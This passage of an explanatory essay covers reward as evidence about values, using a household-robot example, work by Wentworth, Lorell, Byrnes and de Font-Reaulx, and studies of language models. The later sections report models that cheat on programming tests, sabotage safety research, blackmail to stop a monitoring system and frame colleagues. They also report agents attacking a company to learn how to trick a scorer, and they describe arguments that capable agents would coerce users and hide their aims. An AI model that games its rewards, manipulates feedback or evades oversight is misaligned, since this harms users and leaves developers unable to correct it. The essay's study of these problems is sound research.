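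Some of these problems have no solution. Parisi and colleagues call a problem solvable if at least one policy is best under every reward function that fits what the agent can observe. If the robot can never learn whether the owner wants the study cleaned, there may be no such policy. If it never sees any reward, every policy could be best, and the problem is *hopeless*. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) looks for the policy with the best worst-case performance when some rewards can never be observed.

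For solvable problems with finitely or countably many states and actions, an agent that learns a table of rewards provably finds the best policy if two conditions hold. The agent must have some chance of seeing the reward for every action in every state, and the monitor must be truthful, meaning that each number is either correct or missing. The framework also allows false rewards, such as a sensor that reads 1 in the shower, but the proof doesn't cover them.

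Mohammedalamen and Bowling's method doesn't need to observe every reward, but the rewards it observes must be correct. Their simulated robot waters eight plants on a ten-by-ten grid, earning +1 for watering a dry plant and −1 for a wet one. A neural network learned the reward function from monitored states and applied it to unmonitored ones. The robot behaved nearly optimally in some environments that are formally unsolvable, because the unobserved rewards followed the same pattern as the observed ones.

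If the pattern the network has learned doesn't hold, it predicts the wrong rewards. A robot that has earned praise for watering ferns in the kitchen might overwater a cactus in a bedroom where nobody is watching. One safeguard is to train several reward models, sample N of them at each planning step, and improve the policy using the average of the k lowest estimates. A small k makes the robot cautious about plants on which the models disagree, but it doesn't protect against a faulty sensor that has sent +1 for every plant.

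## Reward as evidence in people

People have reward signals, such as the pleasure of a sweet taste or the pain of a burn, though no one sends them these signals. Several writers argue that people treat them as evidence about their own values, much as a household robot can treat the numbers its owner sends as evidence about the task the owner has in mind.

John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed in a 2024 forum post that people treat reward as evidence about their own values. They start from how people talk about what they want. Someone takes up sailing, finds it dull, and says they only thought they wanted to sail. Someone else chases promotions for years and then decides they were following a social script. Both are saying that they were wrong about their own values.

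Wentworth and Lorell distinguish "learning" from "learning about". A rat that stops pressing a useless lever has learned, because its behaviour has adapted to its surroundings. To learn *about* something, a learner needs an internal representation of it, which it corrects as evidence arrives. Reinforcement learning requires only adaptation, but Wentworth and Lorell think people also keep a kind of internal representation of their own values.

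This raises two puzzles. Facts about how the world is don't settle how it ought to be, so it is unclear where evidence about values could come from. The brain also seems to have a reward signal that affects what people find valuable, but the signal isn't the same as their values, so its role is unclear. Wentworth and Lorell answer both by treating reward as the evidence about values. This doesn't derive an "ought" from an "is", because the brain's model must already link values to rewards, just as the robot's designer has to supply a likelihood.

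One reader objected that a person who tries something and finds it disappointing has learned about that thing, not about their values, and that a teenager who gives up an ideal has simply changed. People also say "I used to care about that", which suggests a change of values rather than a discovery. The argument from everyday language therefore shows only that people sometimes think they can be wrong about their values.

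### Explaining away disgust

Wentworth and Lorell's main example is a dish called escamoles. A diner tries it, enjoys it and values it highly. The diner then learns that escamoles are ant larvae, pictures them squirming, feels disgusted and values the dish less. But the diner realises that the thought of eating any insect would have caused disgust, so the reaction is only weak evidence about escamoles. The diner raises their estimate of the dish's value again, though not all the way, and may still feel some disgust.

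This is *explaining away*. If either of two independent causes could have produced an observed effect, learning that one was present makes the other less likely. Lorell illustrates it with a wet pavement, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler that runs at random times. If you find out it rained, you have less reason to think the sprinkler was on.

Suppose that after the first taste the diner gives a probability of 0.2 to "I don't really value this food", and 0.5 to having an automatic aversion to insects. A real dislike would always cause disgust, an aversion alone would cause it 80% of the time, and nothing else would. Bayes' rule then gives:

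| What the diner knows | Calculation | Probability of a real dislike |
|---|---|---|
| The food tasted good | | 0.20 |
| The thought of larvae caused disgust | 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8) | 0.38 |
| The same, and the aversion is certain | 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8) | 0.24 |

Similarly, if a sadist is sure that their enjoyment of hurting people is hardwired, that enjoyment is weaker evidence that they value causing pain.

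The calculation assumes that an automatic aversion isn't one of the diner's values. Another reader questioned such assumptions with the example of someone who loves singing but finds it meaningless when ill. The illness may be distorting the reward, or the person may value singing only when healthy, and no reward the person ever receives could distinguish between these explanations.

The reply was that this is normal for hidden variables. In the standard model of an ideal gas, the temperature determines how widely the particles' velocities vary, but even someone who knew every velocity would be slightly unsure of the temperature. Two people with the same rewards could likewise reach different conclusions because they started with different priors. The answer is coherent, but the analogy is only partly reassuring, because the velocities allow a very precise estimate of the temperature, while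 the singer's rewards don't favour either description.

### Values as a short description of rewards

If reward is evidence, it should be evidence of something. Wentworth and Lorell address this in a follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*. They imagine a television showing a computer-generated object called a squirgle. No squirgle exists anywhere else, but a viewer can still discover a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will be there later. The squirgle is "a thing" to the extent that the idea of a single object helps compress the images into a shorter description.

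On this view, a person has values to the extent that one consistent set of values compactly describes their reward signals. Wentworth and Lorell accept that this is an empirical claim. If someone's rewards have no such description, a sceptic who says the person has no real values would be right.

The definition is meant to separate a change in values from a change in beliefs about them. Ageing and pregnancy alter people's rewards for long periods, so the shortest description of those rewards uses one set of values before the change and another after it. By contrast, someone may believe they want power no matter what it takes, then feel squeamish about harming a colleague to get it. If they would have felt squeamish at any earlier time, one set of values describes their rewards throughout, and only their belief has changed.

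The follow-up treats a drug rush differently. If half the television screen turns blue, viewers assume the television is faulty, because they know televisions often fail this way. People who know drugs interfere with reward can discount a rush for the same reason. But compression alone doesn't justify discounting the rush, because a regular user's rewards might compress very well if we say that the user values the drug. The argument therefore depends on separate knowledge of how reward signals go wrong.

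A reader of the follow-up asked about a person who loses all reward signals but gets a device that can program new ones. Whether this person restored their old excitement and disgust or invented new reactions, they would be using their values to choose their rewards. The reply compared the brain to a messaging app that stores messages in a database and keeps copies in a cache. If someone wipes the database, engineers can restore it from the cache, but the database is still normally the source of truth. This is a reasonable defence of the definition in ordinary cases, but it also implies that some information about a person's values can survive, at least for a while, without rewards to support it.

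### Whether reflection leads anywhere in particular

Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher who studies motivation in the brain, agrees that desires shift as people learn and think. He doubts that they converge on any fact about what a person values, though the phrase "learning about" values seems to imply that they do.

Wentworth and Lorell's side replied that their main claim is only about how the brain models itself. Suppose a program treats it as certain that its input shows the Game of Life, a simulation of patterns on a grid, but the input comes from a webcam. The program will try to learn where the patterns are, although there are none. People could be making a similar mistake about their values, and the follow-up's definition is meant to show that they aren't.

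Byrnes gives his reasons in *Valence & Normativity*. By *valence* he means a brain signal that marks the current thought as good or bad. He argues that all valence comes ultimately from innate drives, such as avoiding pain, eating when hungry and being liked, and spreads between ideas that occur together. Reflection depends on valence too. Someone who comes to like the thought "I should trust my gut" will reason differently from then on, so the outcome may depend on the order in which ideas come up, or the person may keep cycling through the same views without settling. Mathematics is different because fixed axioms determine what follows. Byrnes also expects people to reach different conclusions because their drives differ in strength.

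Byrnes argues from a theory of the brain and offers no measurements of where reflection leads. But if he is right, the comparison with ordinary evidence is less convincing, because a person who reflects to discover their values may also be changing them, like an agent that can influence what it learns about its task.

### Why people disown some urges

Byrnes disagrees more strongly with the treatment of drugs. In the comments on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, he points out that some people say a drug is awesome, while others say it hacks their reward system. He explains the difference by separating the thought of a thing from the thought of oneself pursuing it. If the drug seems good but "myself pursuing the drug" seems bad, the person treats the urge as an intrusion. If both seem good, the person says "I want it".

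A person can switch between these attitudes. Someone who takes an allergy pill and becomes drowsy may blame the pill at first. As the drowsiness gets worse, they may decide that work and New Year's resolutions don't matter and that they want to sleep. The pill is still causing the feeling, but they now regard the wish to sleep as their own.

A smoker who wants to quit, for example, comes to dislike the urge itself. Byrnes expects the smoker to smoke when paying attention to the sensations of smoking, and to refrain when thinking about what sort of person they want to be. People think about their self-image when they talk about their values, because they consider how listeners will react. According to Byrnes, this is why even sincerely stated values can be quite different from what people do.

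The reply was that the two accounts are compatible. A person's model of the world includes a model of themselves, so they can assign different values to a drug and to being someone who pursues it. This allows for the distinction but doesn't fully answer Byrnes. If people disown urges mainly by explaining them away, learning how a drug works should make them trust the rush less. If Byrnes is right, two people who know the same pharmacology could still disagree about the drug because only one of them likes being a drug user.

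### Salt-starved and thirsty rats

Another reader thought the follow-up came too close to equating values with rewards. The reader pointed out that very salty water is unpleasant to a healthy rat but rewarding to one deprived of salt, and preferred to say that the rat always values *homeostasis*, the stable internal condition its body needs. The reply applied the compression test. If "keep sodium at a healthy level" describes the rewards better than a switch from disliking salt to liking it, the rat's values haven't changed.

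In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment*, Byrnes describes an experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge. They showed rats a stick that came out of a wall for eight seconds, then sprayed extremely salty water into the rats' mouths. The rats learned to dread the stick. The researchers then gave them injections that create a strong feeling of salt deprivation, which these rats had never experienced. Almost at once, the rats rushed to the stick and gnawed it, although no salt came.

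A learner that only averaged its past rewards would have kept avoiding the stick. *Reward Bases* describes a model that avoids this problem by learning a separate value for each type of reward and weighting each value by the body's current needs. If a lever predicts one unit of food and the weight on food drops from 1 to 0.2, the lever's value drops to 0.2 before the animal eats anything. The reward signal itself also depends on the body. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that a salty solution reduced the activity of rats' dopamine neurons below normal, but after sodium depletion it caused larger peaks than sugar did.

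In another experiment that Byrnes discusses, Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar-water and pull a chain for food, then tested them when they were thirsty but not hungry. The rats favoured the lever only if they had previously drunk sugar-water while thirsty. Byrnes suggests that innate circuits can respond to bodily needs when a taste is imminent, as it was when the stick appeared, but not when the taste is still several steps away.

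The thirsty rats fit the evidential account well, because they had to taste sugar-water while thirsty to learn what it was worth in that state. The salt-deprived rats did not need such evidence, so at least some of an animal's valuation seems to be innate. A theory in which rewards supply all the information about values would therefore be too simple.

### Two demands on reward

De Font-Reaulx reached a similar view by asking what, if anything, the reward in reinforcement learning corresponds to in people. In a May 2026 talk, he said that reward has to provide a simple signal that updates estimates of value and also be something the agent ultimately tries to achieve.

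One answer, *nativism*, identifies reward with innate signals triggered by things like food, sex and injury. These signals are simple enough to drive learning, but they poorly describe what people are trying to achieve. If people aimed only to maximise innate reward, science and love would be worthwhile only as ways of producing more of it, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that maximised the signal. Yet people regard compulsive phone scrolling as a problem and can resist it on reflection.

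Another answer identifies reward with success in achieving acquired goals. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, start from what they call the reward paradox. A program playing a video game receives its score directly, but nothing in nature sends an animal a score. The taste of an apple is a sensory observation like any other, so the animal has to infer its value. They suggest that people learn target levels, or *setpoints*, for things such as financial stability and moral worth, as well as having them for hunger and thirst. Reward is then the reduction in distance to the target:

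reward = d(x, x\*) − d(x′, x\*)

Here x is the current condition, x′ the condition after acting, and x\* the target. Suppose a person is 3 units short of food and 4 short of water. Their straight-line distance from the target is 5 units. One unit of water reduces this to √(3² + 3²), or 4.24, for a reward of 0.76. One unit of food reduces it to √(2² + 4²), or 4.47, for a reward of 0.53. Once the person has had enough water, drinking more no longer reduces the distance, so it stops being rewarding.

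De Font-Reaulx has two objections to the goal-based approach. First, acquiring a new goal looks like a form of learning, and learning already requires something to aim at, so the explanation risks an infinite regress. Second, proving a famous theorem and taking in calories play very different roles in someone's life, and it is hard to see how both could be the same simple signal.

His own answer, evidentialism, meets the two demands separately, with innate signals that update a person's estimates and a target that is a hidden quantity he calls *basic value*. He compares this with sight. Light from a distant tree produces a signal in the retina, and the brain uses that signal to estimate how far away the tree is, rather than to estimate something about the retina.

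Basic value need not correspond to anything outside the mind. De Font-Reaulx imagines Kurt, who tries to maximise holiness. We could explain Kurt's behaviour completely even if nothing in the world were holy. This view avoids committing to objective values, but it leaves open what would make Kurt's estimates accurate.

### Learning with a hidden parameter

In the formal version, a parameter θ, hidden from the agent, determines the basic value u_θ(s, a, s′) of taking action a in state s and reaching s′. The agent receives a signal o, drawn from P(o | s, a, s′, θ), and can use Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for θ.

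De Font-Reaulx also shows that the agent can sometimes do without Bayes' rule. It can put the signal o in place of the reward in the ordinary temporal-difference update. With a separate estimate for each state, this converges to the correct values if the signal is unbiased given the transition, in addition to the usual conditions for temporal-difference learning. Writing θ\* for the true parameter, the condition is:

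E[o | s, a, s′, θ\*] = u_θ\*(s, a, s′)

The signal can be wrong on any one occasion, as long as it is right on average for each transition. Suppose a walk is worth 0.5, but for reasons unrelated to the walk, it feels like 1 half the time and 0 the other half. The estimate will settle at 0.5 if the learning steps gradually get smaller.

De Font-Reaulx illustrates failure with a person whose basic value is healthy eating but whose reward signal responds to sugar. Suppose a doughnut has a true value of −0.5 but produces a signal of +1. If we ignore later rewards and use a learning rate η of 0.1, the estimated value rises from 0 to 0.88 after twenty doughnuts, and more experience moves it further from the true value. Reading that a doughnut contains 600 calories can lower the person's desire for it, but this correction comes from reasoning, which the temporal-difference rule leaves out.

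Wentworth and Lorell's definition could lead to a different conclusion about the same person. If the signals always track sugar, "this person values sugar" is a very short description of them. We would need other evidence that the person values health to say that the signals are misleading. Their definition also allows values to change with age, while de Font-Reaulx holds that basic value stays fixed and only the estimates change.

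### Whether such an agent would wirehead

De Font-Reaulx argues that a rational evidentialist agent doesn't wirehead, because doing so would produce misleading evidence about its own target. He compares a manufactured reward to an optical illusion, which people can discount "once we know its source". Everitt and Hutter's result about agents that take every reward at face value shows that knowing the source is essential.

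Taking a pill that always produces a reward signal of +1 is like the robot itself pressing +1 on the handset. A person who knows where the signal comes from can discount it, but one who treats it as evidence that the pill is worthwhile will grow more convinced with every dose.

A person who learned only by the temporal-difference rule couldn't discount the rush. The pill biases the signal, so their estimate of the pill's value would rise towards 1. The convergence result requires an unbiased signal, so it can't support the claim about wireheading. Knowing that some rewards are false isn't enough either. As *Theorem 16* showed, an evidential agent can still do very badly if it can't tell which ones are false.

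This may help explain why people can know that a phone feed exploits them and keep scrolling. Their reflective beliefs could discount the reward while a simpler learning process continues to learn from it without any discount. Evidentialism explains well why someone might want to stop, but it doesn't imply that they will.

### How people acquire new rewards

All these accounts have to explain how people come to want things that had no value for them at birth. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) reviews evidence for two ways people come to want such things for their own sake.

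In *conditioned reinforcement*, a neutral stimulus becomes rewarding after it has repeatedly come before a reward. For example, rats that have seen a light before receiving food will later press a lever that turns on the light. In 2005, Parkinson and colleagues tested whether the rats were only hoping for food by pairing the food with a chemical that made them ill. The rats no longer had a reason to want the food, but they still pressed the lever for the light.

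Temporal-difference learning could produce this result. If the food is worth 1 and each pairing closes a fifth of the gap between the light's value and the food's, the light's value rises from 0 to 0.67 after five pairings. Making the food unpleasant later doesn't change that value unless the light and food appear together again. Rigoli proposes that this stored value then becomes part of the animal's reward function.

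Values can also pass from one stimulus to another. In an experiment by Rescorla, animals learned that a light came before food, and then that a tone came before the light. After he made the food less valuable, they stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone. Nobody has checked whether animals would work to hear such a tone after the food has lost its value.

Most of this evidence comes from animals, but Rigoli cites a gambling study in which people avoided options whose payouts came with a cue they had learned to associate with punishment. Acquired rewards can stop motivating behavior if the original reward stops coming. But in related experiments, conditioned responses can return in a new setting, so the learned value may survive. People's ethical values seem to form largely in childhood and adolescence and change little afterwards.

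An evidentialist could explain these findings by saying that the rats mistakenly attributed value to the light because the light and the food had always come together. Rigoli holds that the light became valuable to them in its own right. The lever presses alone can't show which account is correct.

The other process is *imitative incentive learning*, in which a person adopts a goal they see someone else pursuing. Unlike learning from praise, it doesn't require anyone to reward the learner. Rigoli suggests that it evolved to make better use of social learning and to help people cooperate. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's follow-up describes a related case where a child with hard-working friends comes to find dutiful work rewarding, while the same child with puzzle-loving parents might have come to value intellectual challenges. The reader wasn't sure whether an adult should endorse values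 acquired this way. If values are whatever best compresses the rewards, the two upbringings could give the child different values without either set being mistaken.

It is less clear how people acquire abstract values. Rigoli imagines someone who has learned, through social approval, to enjoy attending religious services, wearing traditional clothes and deferring to their parents. The person's brain might infer that all three involve "respecting tradition", and the person would then pursue tradition in new situations too. This would be very close to inferring a reward function from individual rewards, but Rigoli stresses that the idea is speculative and still needs testing.

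## Risks when the designer does not know the tasks in advance

People who try to work out what they value have nobody to tell them whether they are right. The designer of the household robot is in much the same position if the owner chooses the task only after buying the robot.

A designer who knows the task can look for it in the list of candidate tasks, use Abel and colleagues' algorithm to find out whether a reward function over the robot's states can express it, and compare the learned function with the correct rewards in states the robot did not train on. All three checks require knowing the task. Without that knowledge, the designer can only hold back some of the owner's numbers and see whether the robot predicts them. This tests how well the robot has learned the signal, but a function that ties reward to a bare table can pass as easily as one that ties it to the mug.

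### When the real task is not on the list

Suppose the robot has the same three candidate tasks as before, "put cups in the sink", "put blue things in the sink" and "make the person smile", with the same priors and likelihoods, but the owner wants dirty things in the sink. That task isn't on the list, and the robot has no feature for dirt.

The owner usually drinks from a blue cup and keeps a red one for guests. On each of ten evenings, the robot puts both cups in the sink. The blue cup is dirty on nine evenings and the red cup on one. The owner makes no mistakes in giving feedback, so the robot receives +1 nine times for the blue cup and once for the red cup.

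| Candidate task | Prior | Rewards that match its likelier prediction | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put cups in the sink | 0.5 | 10 of 20 | less than 0.0001 |
| Put blue things in the sink | 0.3 | 18 of 20 | 0.9997 |
| Make the person smile | 0.2 | 10 of 20 | 0.0003 |

The robot is now almost certain that its task is "blue things", which nobody gave it. The rewards show no obvious sign of the error, because the likelihood allows the owner one mistake in ten and "blue things" fails on only two rewards out of twenty. The robot treats both failures as her mistakes. On held-out rewards from similar evenings, "blue things" would score about 90%, which is what the designer would expect from the right task.

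The robot then stops moving red cups, so it stops collecting the evidence that could correct its mistake. When guests leave ten dirty red cups on the table, it ignores them. It may well put a clean blue vase in the sink.

If the list had included "put dirty things in the sink" with a prior of only 0.01, and the robot could detect dirt, the two exceptions would have favoured that task over "blue things" by 81 to 1. Its posterior would have been about 0.73. Giving the task a low prior therefore does little harm here compared with omitting the task or the feature it depends on.

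One partial safeguard is to add a "none of these" candidate, under which +1 and silence are equally likely. With a prior of 0.1, its probability would have ended at about 0.0002, because "blue things" predicted the rewards far better than a coin toss. The safeguard works only when every listed task predicts the rewards badly. Even then, it shows the designer that something is missing but not what the robot should do.

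### Tasks that change and rewards from several people

The calculation above assumes that the task stays the same. Suppose the robot considers only "cups" and "blue things", starts with even odds between them, and puts red cups in the sink twenty times without a reward. The owner then changes her mind and wants all cups in the sink. Under the ordinary rule, each rewarded red cup cancels one unrewarded red cup, so the robot would need twenty rewards just to return to even odds.

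The designer can make the robot forget. Before each new reward, it replaces a small part of its beliefs with the original prior:

P(task) ← 0.99 × P(task) + 0.01 × prior

Each task now has a probability of at least half a percent before every update, and three rewarded red cups are enough to raise "cups" to about 82%. But the robot also becomes easier to mislead. If the owner has not changed her mind and presses the button by mistake twice in a row, "cups" rises to about 33%. The designer also has to guess how often the owner will change her mind. Forgetting doesn't help if her new task is not on the list.

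Feedback from several people can cause stranger behaviour. Suppose the owner and her partner share the handset and are equally likely to respond. She wants all cups in the sink, he wants only blue things there, and the robot assumes that one person sends all the feedback. A red cup then earns +1 half the time. Each +1 multiplies the odds of "cups" over "blue things" by nine, and each silence divides them by nine. After 100 red cups, 55 rewards and 45 silences would be an ordinary result, but it would make the robot favour "cups" at odds of about 3.5 billion to one. A later run of silences could make it just as sure of "blue things". The evidence is evenly balanced on average, but the robot doesn't consider the possibility that two people disagree, so it swings between the two tasks it does consider.

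Separate handsets would let the robot learn a task for each person, but the designer would then need a rule for the red cups, on which the owner and her partner really do disagree. Adding up their rewards gives more influence to whoever sends larger numbers or presses more often. If the robot serves whoever is at home, it has a reason to put off work until the more easily pleased person is in, much like the child who chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask.

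### Acting before the task is clear

Wrong beliefs do the most harm when the robot can't undo what it does. Suppose it finds a pile of old newspapers. If the owner wants them gone, recycling them is worth 1. If she wants to keep them, it is worth −10. The robot believes with probability p that she wants them gone. It can recycle them today, or wait until tomorrow, when she will tell it what she wants. With a discount of 0.99 per day, the two plans are worth:

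Recycle today: p − 10(1 − p)

Wait for her answer: 0.99p

At p = 0.95, recycling today is worth 0.45 and waiting 0.94. Waiting is the better plan unless p is above about 0.999.

In a comment on *Reward Function Design*, paul dfr makes the general argument that an agent unsure whether its reward signal is accurate should hesitate to take irreversible actions, because later evidence might show that it was wrong about what is valuable. Steven Byrnes, who wrote the post, was not convinced that the distinction behind this argument was useful. To Byrnes, a reward function is whatever fills the reward function slot in a learning algorithm, and how the trained agent relates to it is a separate question that depends on the algorithm. He asked for an example of an evidential algorithm.

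In reply, the commenter described an agent much like de Font-Reaulx's, which maximises a hidden value θ but sees only a noisy signal of it, r = θ + ε. If the agent's initial estimate of θ is 0 and its uncertainty about θ is as large as the noise in the signal, a reward of 1 raises its estimate only to 0.5. The commenter was not aware of a well-known algorithm that fits exactly, but thought designers could adapt existing Bayesian ones.

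The argument is sound for the newspapers, but it depends on several conditions. The robot must expect to learn something by waiting. If the owner never comments on newspapers, waiting doesn't improve the decision, and at p = 0.95 the robot's best choice by its own estimate is to recycle them. Waiting must also be harmless, which it isn't if a pipe is leaking. Finally, the robot must have enough doubt, because if it were as sure about the newspapers as it was about "blue things", at 0.9997, it would recycle them at once.

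An agent can also keep its own options open at other people's expense. Money, tools and spare time are useful for almost any task, so an agent that doesn't yet know its task has a reason to collect them. The option-value argument favours caution only if the agent also counts the options it takes away from others.

### A reward built from measured signals

Instead of listing tasks, a designer could let each user shape the reward. Silver and Sutton (2025) sketch such a design in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They object to training an agent on an expert's judgments of actions whose consequences no one has seen yet, because the agent then can't discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate. They prefer rewards that measure the consequences. For example, a user can report whether a cake was tasty, which is better evidence about the recipe than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

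No single measurement suits every user. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs a reward. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might be their exam results. The user's reported satisfaction then adjusts the network. A simple version for fitness would be:

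r = w₁ × steps + w₂ × hours of sleep − w₃ × resting heart rate

Suppose w₁ starts too high, and the agent keeps telling the user to walk more. The user reports feeling exhausted, so the upper level of learning lowers w₁ and raises w₂. The lower level then learns to earn the new reward. This approach is attractive because a few reports from the user can direct a lot of learning from measurements that arrive all day.

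Silver and Sutton think learning the reward function from feedback could make agents safer, because people could correct a bad reward function step by step. In their example, an agent that makes paperclips would get a different reward function once people showed concern, before it used up the Earth's resources. They acknowledge that this does not guarantee perfect alignment, and that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene.

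Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that a sufficiently capable agent would defeat this plan. The agent could raise the fitness reward by forcing the user to exercise or by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker, and it could raise the reward for learning Spanish by bribing or threatening whoever runs the exam. Adding the user's satisfaction to the reward gives the agent a reason to force or manipulate the user into reporting satisfaction.

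Byrnes imagines a reward function with 100 adjustable weights and argues that every setting would lead a powerful agent to behave dangerously, so a clever method of choosing between settings would not help. Today, if an agent does the wrong thing, its developers switch it off, change the reward and try again. But an agent that plans well enough will treat this as an obstacle and hide what it is trying to do.

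The objection that an agent might force people to give good feedback applies to an agent that maximises feedback, and Silver and Sutton note that their proposal can be viewed this way. An agent that treats feedback as evidence about the reward function would have less reason to coerce people, but only if the designer gave it a likelihood that accounts for coercion.

The objection about the 100 weights is harder to answer, because it raises the problem of the missing task again. If no combination of steps, sleep and heart rate matches what the user means by fitness, the system can't find one, however much honest feedback it gets. Silver and Sutton's network could be much more flexible than a weighted sum, so it might be able to represent a good reward function, but nobody has shown that it can, or that the system would learn that function from feedback in time.

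In a podcast interview that Byrnes quotes, Silver said that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would change course as soon as it began to cause distress. Silver did not claim to have the answers and said that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. Byrnes replies that the hard part is writing a reward function that gives an agent this goal in the first place.

A reader of the post suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway before they can build extremely capable agents. Byrnes agreed that companies could probably train flagrant lying and cheating out of the models of that time, because people can see and penalise such behaviour. But Byrnes expects the problem to return in agents that rely much more on reinforcement learning. An agent with a short horizon, as in Cohen's designs, would lack the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton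 want. The dispute is about future agents, and both sides rely on argument instead of experiments.

### What explanations change in language models

Developers can tell a language model in words what a reward is for, then check whether the explanation changes what the model learns from the reward. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment of this kind, in which they trained models by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that allowed cheating, such as passing the tests without solving the problem. Models that learned to cheat also began to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals, which nobody had rewarded. When an instruction during training described the cheating as acceptable, a technique called *inoculation prompting*, the models still cheated but did not become misaligned more broadly.

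In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment with the open model Llama 3.3 70B. They gave 103 programming problems incorrect test cases, so that an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before any test ran, or by writing the expected outputs into its code. By the end of training, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time.

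Jose and Stastny then averaged ten scores for misaligned behaviour. In one test, the model could frame a human colleague for breaking the law, and in another it could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. Five training runs without an explanation ended with scores between 0.25 and 0.36. With an inoculation prompt such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case", the scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

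The rewards followed the same rule in both conditions, but the models learned different things from them. This looks like explaining away. A +1 for cheating could mean that the developers want this trick here, or that breaking rules is generally the way to succeed. If the prompt already describes the trick as acceptable, the reward is weaker evidence for the broader conclusion. The experiment doesn't show that the models make this inference, though. The prompt may simply change which parts of the network the training strengthens. Golechha and colleagues also found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting in the models they tested.

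Jose and Stastny next tried giving the model the explanation before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find and fix weaknesses. The model seemed to accept this, defending the view in debates and approving of its own cheating more than the original model did. Yet after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than the models without an explanation, with scores between 0.37 and 0.55 over four runs.

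The method could create new associations. After reading documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, models that learned to cheat adopted those views. Jose and Stastny suggest that the method failed as an inoculation because the model already associated cheating with bad behaviour, and the documents did not override that association. This should worry a designer because the model's answers did not reveal the failure beforehand. A robot could likewise say it understands what its owner's numbers mean and still learn something else from them.

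An explanation may also work only in the situation where the model first saw it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on examples of insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. The model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions mentioned preparing class materials and a legitimate purpose.

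In another of their experiments, the training answers matched the biography of Adolf Hitler, and the training prompts included an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without the instruction, models trained this way almost never gave Hitler as their name, while models trained without it did so 31% of the time. When tested with the instruction, the models trained this way gave his name nearly every time. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often triggered the behaviour.

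Dubiński and colleagues trained on written examples, so their results are only indirect evidence about rewards. To approximate reinforcement learning more closely, they also trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers it had produced itself. After this training, the original instruction led to misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, and similar instructions led to none. After training on another model's answers, the figure for the original instruction was 21.6%. An explanation that accompanies a reward may therefore be more reliable than these examples suggest, but a designer should test the model both in situations that resemble training and in ordinary ones.

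In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared training on correct behaviour with training on the reasons for it. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Some training data put the model in similar situations, while other data had it advise people facing ethical dilemmas.

| Training data | Approximate size in tokens | Misaligned behaviour in the tests |
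|---|---|---|
| No extra training | | 22% |
| Similar situations, where the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar situations, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| Similar situations, with ethical reasoning, more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people in ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice data worked as well as training on about 28 times as much data from test-like situations, and the model trained on the advice data also did best on a broader check for misaligned behaviour. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the last step in preparing the advice data, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%.

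Good behaviour in a narrow set of situations is consistent with many rules, just as the reward for choosing the blue cup was. The reasons rule out some of those rules. However, this training mostly had the model imitate good answers, so the table doesn't measure inference from rewards. Kutasov and colleagues say they have used the same situations in reinforcement learning with similar effects, but they do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where the rewards encourage it.

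A capable agent may also study the reward for the wrong purpose. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes how investigators from METR and Redwood Research examined agents that had attacked another company during an OpenAI evaluation. The most common reason for the attack in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Such an agent is inferring what the number depends on, but this may not teach it the task, just as a robot that takes the handset apart learns nothing about where the mug belongs. One evaluation doesn't show how often agents behave like this, or what these agents had learned from rewards in training.

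### Asking, deferring and caution

The most direct remedy is to ask the owner, but this takes her time, and the number of possible questions grows quickly with the number of objects. Ten objects with three possible places each give 59,049 states. The robot therefore has to be selective, and it will usually ask questions on which its candidate tasks disagree. If "put dirty things in the sink" is not among its candidates, it never asks about dirt. Once it is 99.97% sure of "blue things", it also assigns almost no value to asking about red cups.

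A fixed rule can help, such as having the robot ask about one object in every twenty, however sure it is. The owner will answer some pointless questions, but she can also correct mistakes the robot can't detect. An open question, such as "why does this go in the sink?", could reveal a missing task if the robot can understand the answer. The wording of a question could still change what the owner wants.

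Deferring means letting the owner overrule the robot. A robot that defers only because it is uncertain will defer less as it grows more confident. Suppose the robot is carrying the clean blue vase to the sink and the owner tells it to stop. If it treats the order like a missing reward, it remains 99.9% sure of "blue things" and concludes that she has probably made a mistake. The designer can instead make the robot stop when told, regardless of what it believes. This protects the vase, but it also gives control to anyone who can give the order, and it doesn't help when nobody is home to give it.

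A cautious robot judges each plan by its worst result under any plausible task, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot did when it avoided lava. Considering more tasks can make the robot less useful. In the flat with 27 states, the owner's three numbers left 24 states that could each be worth −1. A robot that considered all of those possibilities would avoid all 24 states, so it could hardly do any work. The designer can make the robot more useful by shortening the list of tasks it considers, but a shorter list is more likely to leave out the real task.

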